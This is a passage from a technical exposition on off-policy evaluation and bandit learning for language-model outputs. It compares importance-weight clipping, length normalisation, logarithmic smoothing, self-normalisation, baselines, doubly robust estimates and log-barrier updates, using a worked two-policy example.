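Multiplying clipped token ratios does not give a usable estimate for a whole answer. A cap of 1.2 per token still allows a product of 1.2^100 over 100 tokens, or about 8·10^7, so it hardly limits the largest weights. The bias also compounds with each token. If B writes the answers and each of A's token ratios must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the average ratio per token is 0.4 · 1.2 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.96. Over 100 tokens the product averages 0.96^100, or about 0.017, instead of the correct 1. In effect, the estimate is for a policy that gives "1" and "0" a probability of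 0.48 each.

Training systems avoid the product by weighting each token's part of the update by that token's own ratio. Zhang and colleagues explain that this causes a different bias, because the weight doesn't account for how likely the current model was to write the preceding text. They instead weight each token's part by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. The ratios of later tokens average 1, so leaving them out removes variance without adding bias. For A judged on B's answers, the second moment of this product is about 2,200 at token 50, compared with five million for the full answer.

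The proof assumes that each token has its own score, which depends only on the text so far. In practice, Zhang and colleagues give every token the score of the finished answer, which the proof does not cover. A learner that selects among fixed models also has only a score for the finished answer, so it needs the full ratio.

They also widen the clipping range in proportion to √t at token t, because the spread of the log ratio grows at that rate when tokens are independent. But the average log ratio drifts in proportion to t. For A on B's answers, the drift exceeds the spread after about 24 tokens, so the rule suits only policies that are very close together, as successive versions of a model in training usually are. In their mathematics experiments with two model sizes, the method had the best average score among those compared.

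### Length normalisation

Another common method, GSPO, takes the L-th root of the ratio for an answer of L tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays near 1 at any length. If an answer from B has 60 ones out of 100 tokens, the normalised ratio for A is 1.5^0.2, or 1.08, instead of 3,325.

Normalising the ratios removes nearly all the variance, but also nearly all the correction. Suppose the reward is the share of ones in the answer, so that A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. Weighting B's answers by the normalised ratios and dividing by the average weight gives an estimate of 0.402 for A. The weights correspond to a policy one hundredth of the way from B to A, measured by its log-odds of writing a "1". More data makes the estimate converge to that policy's average reward rather than A's.

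Shen and colleagues point out that length also distorts comparisons between answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 600 ones gets the same weight, 1.08, as an answer of 100 tokens with 60 ones, although the longer answer's true ratio is 1.5^200, or about 10^35.

In training, a step towards a better model can be useful even if its size is wrong, so such weights can still work well. Shen and colleagues use the whole-answer ratio without normalisation, but convert it into a weight that rises smoothly and then falls as the ratio grows. In one setting, the weight is 1 for a ratio of 1, 0.12 for a ratio of 2.25, and practically zero for a ratio of 3,325. Their largest model averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. The same weights would badly distort a comparison of fixed policies, because they discard the answers that a candidate writes more often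 than μ does.

### Smooth alternatives to a hard cap

Researchers have proposed many smoother ways of shrinking weights. For text, the important difference is whether a formula changes the ratio or only its denominator. The table applies several of these formulas to A on B's 100-token answers. If every answer has a reward of 1, the true average is 1.

| Method | Weight for 60 ones | Average estimate |
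|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage, ρ | 3,325 | 1 |
| Hard cap, M = 100 | 100 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, ln(1 + 0.01ρ)/0.01 | 353 | 0.29 |
| IX on the ratio, ρ/(1 + 0.01ρ) | 97 | 0.21 |
| Power of the ratio, ρ^0.5 | 58 | 0.13 |
| Power of the denominator, π/μ^0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0005 |
| Constant in the denominator, π/(μ + 0.01) | 6·10^−28 | 10^−30 |

The last two methods adjust only the sequence probability, so their estimates approach zero as answers get longer, like those of EXP4-IX. The other methods depend only on ρ. They are biased here because A and B are very different, and they would have little effect if B were closely related to A.

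Logarithmic smoothing replaces ρr by ln(1 + λρr)/λ. It is the estimate that turns Neu's inequality into an equality, so it is the largest one for which that proof works, and Neu had already listed it for online learning. Sakhi and colleagues developed it for logged data. Let

S_λ = E[(ρr)²/(1 + λρr)],

with the average taken over answers from μ. The bias is at most λS_λ and the variance at most S_λ/n. The variance is also at most 1/(λn), even though the estimate itself has no upper limit. They prove that the resulting guarantee is always at least as strong as the one for adding a constant to the denominator. On one dataset with 16,384 samples, the guaranteed value was within 3.5% of the truth, compared with 4.1% for the constant in the denominator and 13.8% for the empirical Bernstein bound.

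S_λ stays near 1 for a policy that always earns the maximum reward, even if that policy generated the logged data. The first bound on average regret has the same unnecessary 1. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in the original method, this one and the inability to retrain on all past data when a new batch arrives, and changes the estimator to address both.

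Exponents between 0 and 1 also shrink large weights by a continuously adjustable amount. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (2023) studies two forms, π/μ^α and ρ^β. An exponent of 1 gives the unbiased estimate. The best exponent approaches 1 as the log grows and moves towards 0 when data are scarce or the policies are far apart. Length normalisation is the special case β = 1/L, where L is the length of the answer, so its exponent doesn't depend on the amount of data.

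### Dividing by the total weight

Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights:

Σ_k ρ^(k) ℓ^(k) / Σ_k ρ^(k).

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every answer has a loss of 1, the self-normalized estimate is exactly 1, whereas the ordinary estimate from a typical log of B's answers is about 0.5. The self-normalized estimate is biased in finite samples because its numerator and denominator are both random, but the bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

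Self-normalisation can't make up for answers missing from the log. Suppose answers with at least 60 ones earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. A's true average reward is 0.54. Two out of three logs of 10,000 answers from B contain none that earn a reward, so the self-normalised estimate from those logs is exactly zero.

A small total weight can also make the ratio unstable. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proposes a floor under the average weight, which leaves the individual weights unchanged. With enough data, the average weight rarely falls to the floor, so the correction barely changes the estimate. For A and B, the average weight should be 1, but in two thirds of logs it is typically around 0.46 or lower. A floor of 0.5 would therefore often apply and pull the estimate towards zero.

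Guarantees are also harder to obtain, because every answer's weight depends on all the others. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) splits the error into bias, error from the random choice of prompts, and error from the random choice of answers. In the comparison by Sakhi and colleagues, its guarantee was within 25.7% of the truth at 16,384 samples, the loosest of the five they tested.

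### Choosing a policy from a log

An operator usually wants to use logged data to choose the best of N candidates. The estimate must then be reliable for whichever candidate scores highest, and choosing the highest unbiased estimate tends to favor a candidate that scored well by chance because of a large importance ratio. A pessimistic method estimates rewards on the low side, so a candidate needs strong evidence to be chosen.

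Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, show that implicit exploration already provides enough pessimism. Their method picks the policy with the highest average of π(y)r/(μ(y) + γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's expected reward falls short of any candidate π's by at most

ln(2N/δ)/(γn) + 2γC_γ(π), where C_γ(π) = E[Σ_y π(y) r(y)/(μ(y) + γ)]

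and the average is over prompts. They call C_γ the smoothed coverage ratio. Only the comparison policy's coverage appears, so the log need not cover bad candidates well. Earlier results typically required μ to give every action at least some minimum probability.

Only overestimates of a reward can be very large, so the proof bounds overestimates and underestimates separately. It uses Neu's concentration result for overestimates and a short second-moment calculation for underestimates. The method also extends to logs whose behaviour policy changed over time, including logs collected by an online learner.

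Suppose the online shop with ten banners and a million rules has a log of a million visits, with banners chosen uniformly. With δ = 0.01, the bound for a rule that picks one banner per visitor is at most about 0.09.

In their experiments, the actions were the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the correct letter always earned a reward of 1. They varied the behaviour policy and tried 20 values of γ, from 10^−10 to 1. When the behaviour policy tended to choose well, implicit exploration worked for most values of γ, and so did a version that replaces μ + γ with the larger of μ and γ. A third method, with an explicit penalty for poor coverage, was much more sensitive to its setting, because some actions had probabilities as low as 10^−100. When the behaviour policy tended to choose bad actions, larger values of γ made implicit exploration worse.

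Those tiny probabilities belonged to actions the behaviour policy hardly ever chose. With text, even the answers a policy does write have tiny probabilities, which makes the theorem misleading. Without γ and the rewards, the coverage ratio is Σ_y π(y)/μ(y). If the candidate is μ itself, every term is 1 and the sum is K, the number of possible answers, so the ratio for B's coverage of itself is about 10^30. With γ included, γC_γ is almost exactly the candidate's expected reward. The bound then guarantees nothing, because it allows a shortfall of twice that reward.

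The method also selects badly when μ(y) is negligible beside γ, because it then ranks candidates by the average of π(y)r. If B generated the logged answers and every answer earned the same reward, B's estimate would be (0.52/0.48)^100, or about 3,000, times A's, although the two policies are equally good. More generally, the method would favour policies that produce short or predictable answers.

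The cause is the same as in EXP4's classical bound. The estimator adds a constant to a sequence probability, and the proof replaces π(y)² by π(y). Both problems disappear if the operator shrinks the ratio instead. Sakhi and colleagues prove such a result for logarithmic smoothing: the policy with the highest smoothed estimate falls short of the best candidate π* by at most

λS_λ(π*) + 2 ln(2N/δ)/(λn).

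S_λ is at most 1 + χ²(π*‖μ), which depends on how much π* and μ disagree and not on the number of answers. Suppose A is the better of two candidates, A and B, and always earns a reward of 1, with 10,000 answers and δ = 0.01. With the recommended λ of 0.035, the bound is about 0.10 if each answer was equally likely to come from A or B, and 0.90 if B wrote them all. In the second case the bound guarantees almost nothing, because the answers provide little evidence about A.

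They also tested policy selection in 110 trials with four policies, one of which had generated the logged data. Picking the policy with the highest ordinary or self-normalised estimate sometimes selected a worse policy than the one already in use. The pessimistic methods never selected a worse one, and of these methods, logarithmic smoothing found the best policy most often.

### Does the form of shrinkage matter?

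Published comparisons often change both the formula for the weights and the rule for learning from them. In *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) applied the same learning rule to four kinds of weights on image-classification tasks. Putting a floor under the denominator, adding a constant to it and raising it to a power performed about equally well. The fourth, the harmonic weight ρ/((1 − λ)ρ + λ), did somewhat worse. Earlier work had credited raising the denominator to a power with a large advantage, but Aouali and colleagues conclude that the advantage may have come from the learning rule. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) adds that better estimates do not necessarily lead to better policies.

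The ranking would probably not hold for whole text answers. The tasks had only ten classes, so a constant in the denominator was comparable in size to the probabilities it adjusted. The three methods that did best all change only the denominator. The harmonic weight depends on the ratio instead, so it is the only one of the four that stays usable when answers are long. Up to a constant factor, it is the same as implicit exploration applied to the ratio.

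Clipping can also fail to share information between policies. *Episodic Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (Sharma, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses each expert's results to estimate the others, and discards an observation if its ratio exceeds a threshold that rises over time. When rewards follow a fixed distribution, the method's regret stays below a constant however long it runs. But it divides by the probability under the expert that made the recommendation, not under the mixture, and scales down each observation according to a divergence that grows exponentially with the ratio. For A and B at 100 tokens, the largest ratio is 1.5^100, and an observation from B would count for about 2·10^−18 of one from A, so the method would in effect treat the two models as separate arms. It also assumes a minimum probability for every action, and its constants depend on that minimum.

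### Pooling similar sentences

All these methods treat two texts as unrelated if they differ by one word. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, instead compute the ratio for a neighbourhood of similar sentences. A kernel K(y′, y) measures how similar two sentences are, for example by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The weight for an observed sentence y is

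Σ_{y′} K(y′, y) π(y′) / Σ_{y′} K(y′, y) μ(y′).

Two models that differ only in whether they start their responses with "Certainly" may share nearly all their neighbourhoods, so one model's scores can inform the estimate for the other.

A wider neighbourhood makes the policies overlap more and reduces the variance. It also adds bias if the sentences it pools have different rewards and the two policies favour different sentences among them. Suppose the overseer looks only at the last ten tokens of each answer from A and B. Pooling all answers with the same last ten tokens cuts the second moment from five million to 4.67 and adds no bias. Pooling answers by their number of ones would leave the second moment unchanged, because answers with equally many ones already have the same ratio.

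Kiyohara and colleagues applied the idea to choosing among prompts for a fixed language model that writes film descriptions. With 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged descriptions, their method improved the reward about five times as much as the alternatives on average. A second model, trained on film ratings, supplied the rewards in place of real users. In a separate simulation with 1,000 actions, their method did better with 500 observations than the other methods did with 8,000.

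The sums over sentences are averages under π and μ, so an operator can estimate them by generating extra answers, without access to token probabilities. With a narrow kernel, a limited sample may contain no similar answers, which makes the denominators tiny again. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce this problem by training a model to predict the denominator. The model tends to overestimate very small values, which also puts a soft cap on the weights.

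## Lower variance without added bias

Implicit exploration and clipping reduce variance by making estimates too low on average. Other methods reduce variance while keeping estimates correct on average. The simplest is to subtract a guess at the loss before applying the importance ratio.

### Baselines

A baseline b is a guess at the loss that the learner fixes before it draws the answer. The estimate for policy i becomes

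b + ρ_i(ℓ − b).

ρ_i averages 1 under the mixture, so for any value of b the estimate averages b + L_i − b = L_i, which is policy i's true expected loss. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) give the same proof for logged data in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*.

A baseline helps most when losses cluster around it. Suppose policies A and B generate 100-token answers and are selected with equal probability, and losses have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 regardless of the text. The ordinary estimate for A has a variance of 0.62. A baseline of b = 0.8 lowers this to 0.019, which is the variance of the losses times the ratio's second moment of 1.93. If losses are instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best baseline lowers the variance only from 0.72 to 0.48.

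The variance still has the second moment of the ratio as a factor, so a baseline cannot make a log from a very different policy usable. If B writes all the answers and the losses scatter around 0.8, the variance is about 50,000 even with b = 0.8. The standard error from 10,000 answers is then 2.2, which is larger than the whole range of possible losses.

Unlike subtracting the observed loss in the proof about average regret, using a baseline changes the selection probabilities, because it replaces ℓ with ℓ − b in the part of the estimate that differs between policies. If every answer has loss b, the selection probabilities stay fixed with the baseline but drift randomly under EXP4.

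Gupta and colleagues derive the baseline with the lowest variance. In terms of losses, it is

b* = E[(ρ_i² − ρ_i)ℓ] / E[ρ_i² − ρ_i],

which gives most weight to answers with large ratios. Suppose the loss is the share of zeros in the answer, so that A's expected loss is 0.4. If A and B each write half of the answers, the best baseline for A is 0.393. If B writes them all, it is 0.229, the loss of an answer with 77 ones. B practically never writes such an answer, so an operator cannot estimate the best baseline from B's log. A bad choice can also do harm: when both policies write, b = 1 raises the variance from 0.15 to 0.35.

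Gupta and colleagues tested the method on logs collected while the online shop ZOZOTOWN recommended items uniformly at random. The average relative error was 12.8% without a baseline and 10.8% with the estimated best baseline. Self-normalisation gave 11.1%, which is not clearly different from 10.8%, since the errors had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. The two methods are closely related, because the baseline formula gives the self-normalised estimate when b is set to that estimate.

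### Predicting the loss of each answer

A baseline is the same for every text, but a learner may be able to predict that some answers will score better than others. Let f(y) be the predicted loss of answer y, for example from a reward model, a program trained to imitate the overseer. The doubly robust estimate is

f_i + ρ_i(ℓ − f(Y)), where f_i = Σ_y π_i(y) f(y).

The first term is the predicted average loss of policy i, and the second corrects it using the one answer the overseer scored. On average, the correction equals L_i − f_i, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are very inaccurate.

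The table continues the example in which the loss is the share of zeros. It gives the standard error of the estimate for A from 10,000 scored answers.

| Method | A and B each write half | B writes all |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.0039 | 5.2 |
| Baseline of 0.4 | 0.0006 | 3.9 |
| Best baseline | 0.0006 | 0.93 |
| Exact predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Exact predictor, overseer's scores vary by 0.1 | 0.0014 | 2.2 |

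The last row shows that prediction can reduce variance only so far. Even a perfect predictor cannot account for random variation in the overseer's scores, and the ratio magnifies the remaining error.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, work out what happens when the recorded probabilities are wrong as well. If μ(y) is the true probability of an answer and μ̂(y) the recorded one, the bias is the average, over answers from the candidate, of

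(1 − μ(y)/μ̂(y)) · (predicted loss − true expected loss).

The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, which explains the name. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors. But with long texts, the error from the probabilities may not be small. If the logged probability of each sampled token is 1% too high, then after 100 tokens this error is 1 − 1.01^−100 = 0.63, and the bias is 63% of the predictor's average error.

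Correct probabilities make the first factor zero and so remove the bias, but they do nothing about the variance. For a given prompt, the variance is

E[ρ_i² σ²(Y)] + Var(ρ_i Δ(Y)),

where σ²(y) is the variance of the overseer's scores for answer y and Δ(y) is the predictor's error. Both terms can be huge when the ratios are.

The predictor must not be trained on any answer it helps evaluate. An online learner can meet this condition by training the predictor only on earlier rounds. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the candidate policy must not depend on the samples either, which rules out a candidate chosen for its score on the same log.

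For text, the learner has to estimate f_i by averaging the predicted losses of extra answers from policy i, much as it estimates the bonus in EXP4.P. The doubly robust estimate remains unbiased.

Dudík and colleagues compared the estimates on nine classification datasets, revealing the loss of only one randomly chosen label for each example. The doubly robust estimate had a smaller error than plain importance weighting, while estimates from predictions alone were badly biased. No ratio could exceed 26, the largest number of classes in any of the datasets, so the test provides little evidence about ratios in the millions.

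Ratios can be equally moderate with a language model if the actions are decisions rather than texts. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) evaluated rules for which tool a health coach should use and whether its reply should be detailed. These decisions had only eight combinations, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of the ratios. But the logging probabilities had to be estimated, so the results were not guaranteed to be unbiased. They were also imprecise, with only seven users and 280 rated replies. The 95% interval for always using a tool ran from 0.001 to 0.524.

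### How much predictions reduce regret

Better estimates reduce regret less with experts than with plain arms. *Taking a hint* (Wei, Luo and Agarwal, 2020) adds a loss predictor to an EXP4-type algorithm. Let F be the sum, over all T rounds, of the predictor's largest squared error on any action. The achievable regret is of order √F for plain arms. With experts, it is of order √F · T^(1/4) or √T, whichever is smaller, and no algorithm can improve on this in general. If the predictor's largest error is 0.1 in every round, F is 100 after 10,000 rounds. Both expressions for experts then equal 100, so the predictor does not improve the order of the regret.

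The lower bound's construction uses about √(KT) experts, so the bound does not cover a few language models with an enormous number of possible answers. A learner with N models can have each model write an answer, then predict the losses of these N texts and treat the texts as arms. The rate for plain arms then applies, and F includes only errors on texts that the models wrote.

Predictions also create a problem for exponential weights. An answer that does better than predicted gives a negative estimated loss, which can be very large in magnitude when w_i is small. Wei and colleagues point out that the usual proof fails in this case. A loss of 0 with a baseline of 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of 0.5 in the reward-based version of EXP4. In that version, one answer could raise a selection probability from 0.001 to 0.06.

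### More scores per prompt

If the overseer scores m independent answers from the mixture for each prompt, averaging the estimates divides their variance by m. A baseline may reduce the variance as much without any extra scoring. In the example with the share of zeros, a crude baseline of 0.5 lowers the variance for A from 0.148 to 0.015, about as much as scoring ten answers instead of one.

Scoring one answer from every policy removes the need for ratios. Each score is an unbiased estimate of its policy's loss, with a variance of at most 1/4, but each round requires N scores. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (2013) studies intermediate cases, where the learner consults M of the N experts in each round.

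Whether to spend a fixed number of scores on more prompts or on more answers per prompt depends mainly on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose an operator wants to know the difference in average loss between two policies with no answers in common, and can afford S scores. Let τ be the standard deviation of difficulty across prompts, δ that of the gap between the policies, and σ that of the scores for one policy on one prompt. With the average loss as the baseline, the variance of the estimated difference is

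- (4τ² + δ² + 4σ²)/S with one answer to each of S prompts;
- (2δ² + 4σ²)/S with an answer from each policy to S/2 prompts.

Two answers per prompt are better if τ is more than half of δ, because both policies face the same prompt and its difficulty cancels. With τ = 0.3, δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 scores, the standard error is 0.0066 with one answer per prompt and 0.0035 with two. This probably explains part of the advantage of the router that scored all six models on the same prompts. If a predictor can judge how hard each prompt is, τ shrinks and it becomes better to use more prompts with one answer each.

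Sampling several answers to each prompt also provides a baseline. Han and Hu describe the leave-one-out baseline, which for each answer is the average score of the other answers to that prompt. It reflects the prompt's difficulty, and it adds no bias because it does not depend on the answer being scored. With m answers per prompt, including the answer's own score in the average multiplies the estimated gap between policies by (m − 1)/m. In training, this is equivalent to a smaller learning rate, but an operator who measures the gap from two answers per prompt would get half the true value.

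For the same total number of scores, an online learner has the same worst-case regret bound whether it scores one answer on every prompt or an answer from every policy on a fraction of prompts. Suppose it scores an answer from every policy on a random fraction ε of prompts, divides those losses by ε, and records zeros on all other prompts. The estimates are unbiased, and their average square is at most 1/ε, so the usual proof bounds the expected regret by √(2T ln N/ε). With ε = 1/N, the learner uses about T scores in total, and the bound is √(2NT ln N), the same as for EXP4 over N models.

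The single-run behaviour is much better because no estimate can exceed N, however small a policy's selection probability becomes. For two policies, 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the martingale inequality of Beygelzimer and colleagues limits the overestimate of a policy's total loss to about 514. The learner also doesn't have to show users answers from policies with poor estimated performance. But it needs an overseer who can grade answers that no user sees, so the method works with paid graders but not with clicks.

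If each score costs c, regret plus scoring costs is at most √(2T ln N/ε) + cNεT. For two policies, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.1, scoring both answers on about 9.5% of prompts minimizes this bound at about 570, compared with 2,100 for scoring both answers on every prompt. The best ε shrinks as T^(−1/3), so the minimized bound grows as T^(2/3). *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) covers this problem under the name "paid observations" and obtains the same rate.

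### The log-barrier update

A learner can also keep the ordinary unbiased estimates, with one score per round, and change how it reacts to them. The log-barrier update, which Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, use, adds the estimated loss to the reciprocal of the selection probability:

1/w_i(new) = 1/w_i + η_i(estimated loss of i − λ).

Here λ is the same for every policy and makes the new probabilities add up to one. For policies with no answers in common, the estimated loss is ℓ/w_i, so the new probability, ignoring λ, is w_i/(1 + η_i ℓ). One bad answer can therefore reduce a policy's selection probability by at most a factor of 1 + η_i, however small the probability already is. With η_i = 0.014, a rejected answer lowers a probability of 0.001 to 0.00099, whereas EXP4 would lower it to 2.4·10^−7.

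The second component is a separate learning rate for each policy, which rises as the policy's selection probability falls. The learner keeps a threshold h_i for each policy, initially 2N. Whenever 1/w_i exceeds h_i, it sets h_i to 2/w_i and multiplies η_i by e^(1/ln T), or about 1.11 for 10,000 rounds. The probability must halve again before the next increase, so there are few increases, and η_i never exceeds five times its starting value. If a rarely selected policy starts to outperform the others, the higher rate helps its selection probability recover faster.

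Agarwal and colleagues designed CORRAL for choosing among algorithms that are still learning. An algorithm that is rarely selected gets little feedback, so the learner choosing among them might drop it before it becomes good. Suppose algorithm i would have regret R_i(T) on its own, and this regret grows at most in proportion to the size of the losses it receives. With a learning rate that depends on R_i(T), CORRAL's expected regret is then of order √(NT) + N·R_i(T), up to logarithmic factors. Fixed language models do not learn, so the second term disappears.

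Lee, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Bias no more*, proved that nearly the same algorithm also has a high-probability bound. Their version keeps every selection probability at 1/T or above. In every run, its total loss exceeds the estimated loss of arm i by at most about

O(N ln T/η + η Σ_t ℓ_t) − h_i/(10 η ln T).

The negative term comes from the rising learning rates. The proof measures how far the current probabilities are from always choosing arm i and divides that distance by η_i. The distance is roughly 1/w_i when w_i is small, so each increase in η_i reduces the bound by an amount proportional to 1/w_i.

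The negative term offsets the large estimates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in arm i's total estimated loss is at most of order √(h_i L_i) + h_i, where L_i is its true total loss. The error is large only if w_i was small at some point, which also makes the negative term large. With a small enough η, the negative term cancels the part of the error that grows with h_i. An ordinary martingale inequality would not work here because it requires a range fixed in advance, which would be T. Lee and colleagues prove a version that uses the largest range the run reaches.

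With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

√(N L* ln(N/δ)) + N ln(N/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors, where L* is the total loss of the best arm. If the best of two policies loses only 100 over 10,000 rounds, √(NL*) is 14, compared with 141 for √(NT).

The constants in the proof are too large for the theorem to give an operator a usable guarantee at 10,000 rounds. For two arms and δ = 0.01, the proof requires η to be below about 4·10^−7, and the term N ln T/η alone then exceeds 40 million. The bound for implicit exploration on policies is 740. The theorem does show that biased estimates are unnecessary in principle.

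Lee and colleagues cover arms, linear bandits and problems with changing states, but not expert advice. Their theorem still applies to language models if each model counts as an arm whose loss is that of the answer it would have written. This approach doesn't use what an answer reveals about the other models. Their proof also appears to work with the per-policy estimates ρ_i ℓ, although no published theorem seems to cover them. The proof requires that the estimates be unbiased and at most 1/w_i, and that the products w_i ρ_i add up to one. The mixture meets all these conditions. The bound would still contain N, however similar the candidates are, because the term N ln T/η comes from the update, not the estimates.

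Agarwal and colleagues describe a variant of CORRAL, with the same guarantee, that shares feedback among algorithms that made the same decision. It divides the loss by the total probability of those algorithms and updates all of them. Two language models rarely write the same long answer, so this would almost never help with text.

The log barrier also works better with baselines and predictors than exponential weights do. An answer that beats its baseline can multiply a policy's selection probability by at most about 1/(1 − η_i), which is a 1.4% increase for η_i = 0.014. The exponential update raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.06. Lee and colleagues note that their algorithm can use such predictions if only the estimator is changed, and that its high-probability bounds can then depend on how much the losses vary over time.
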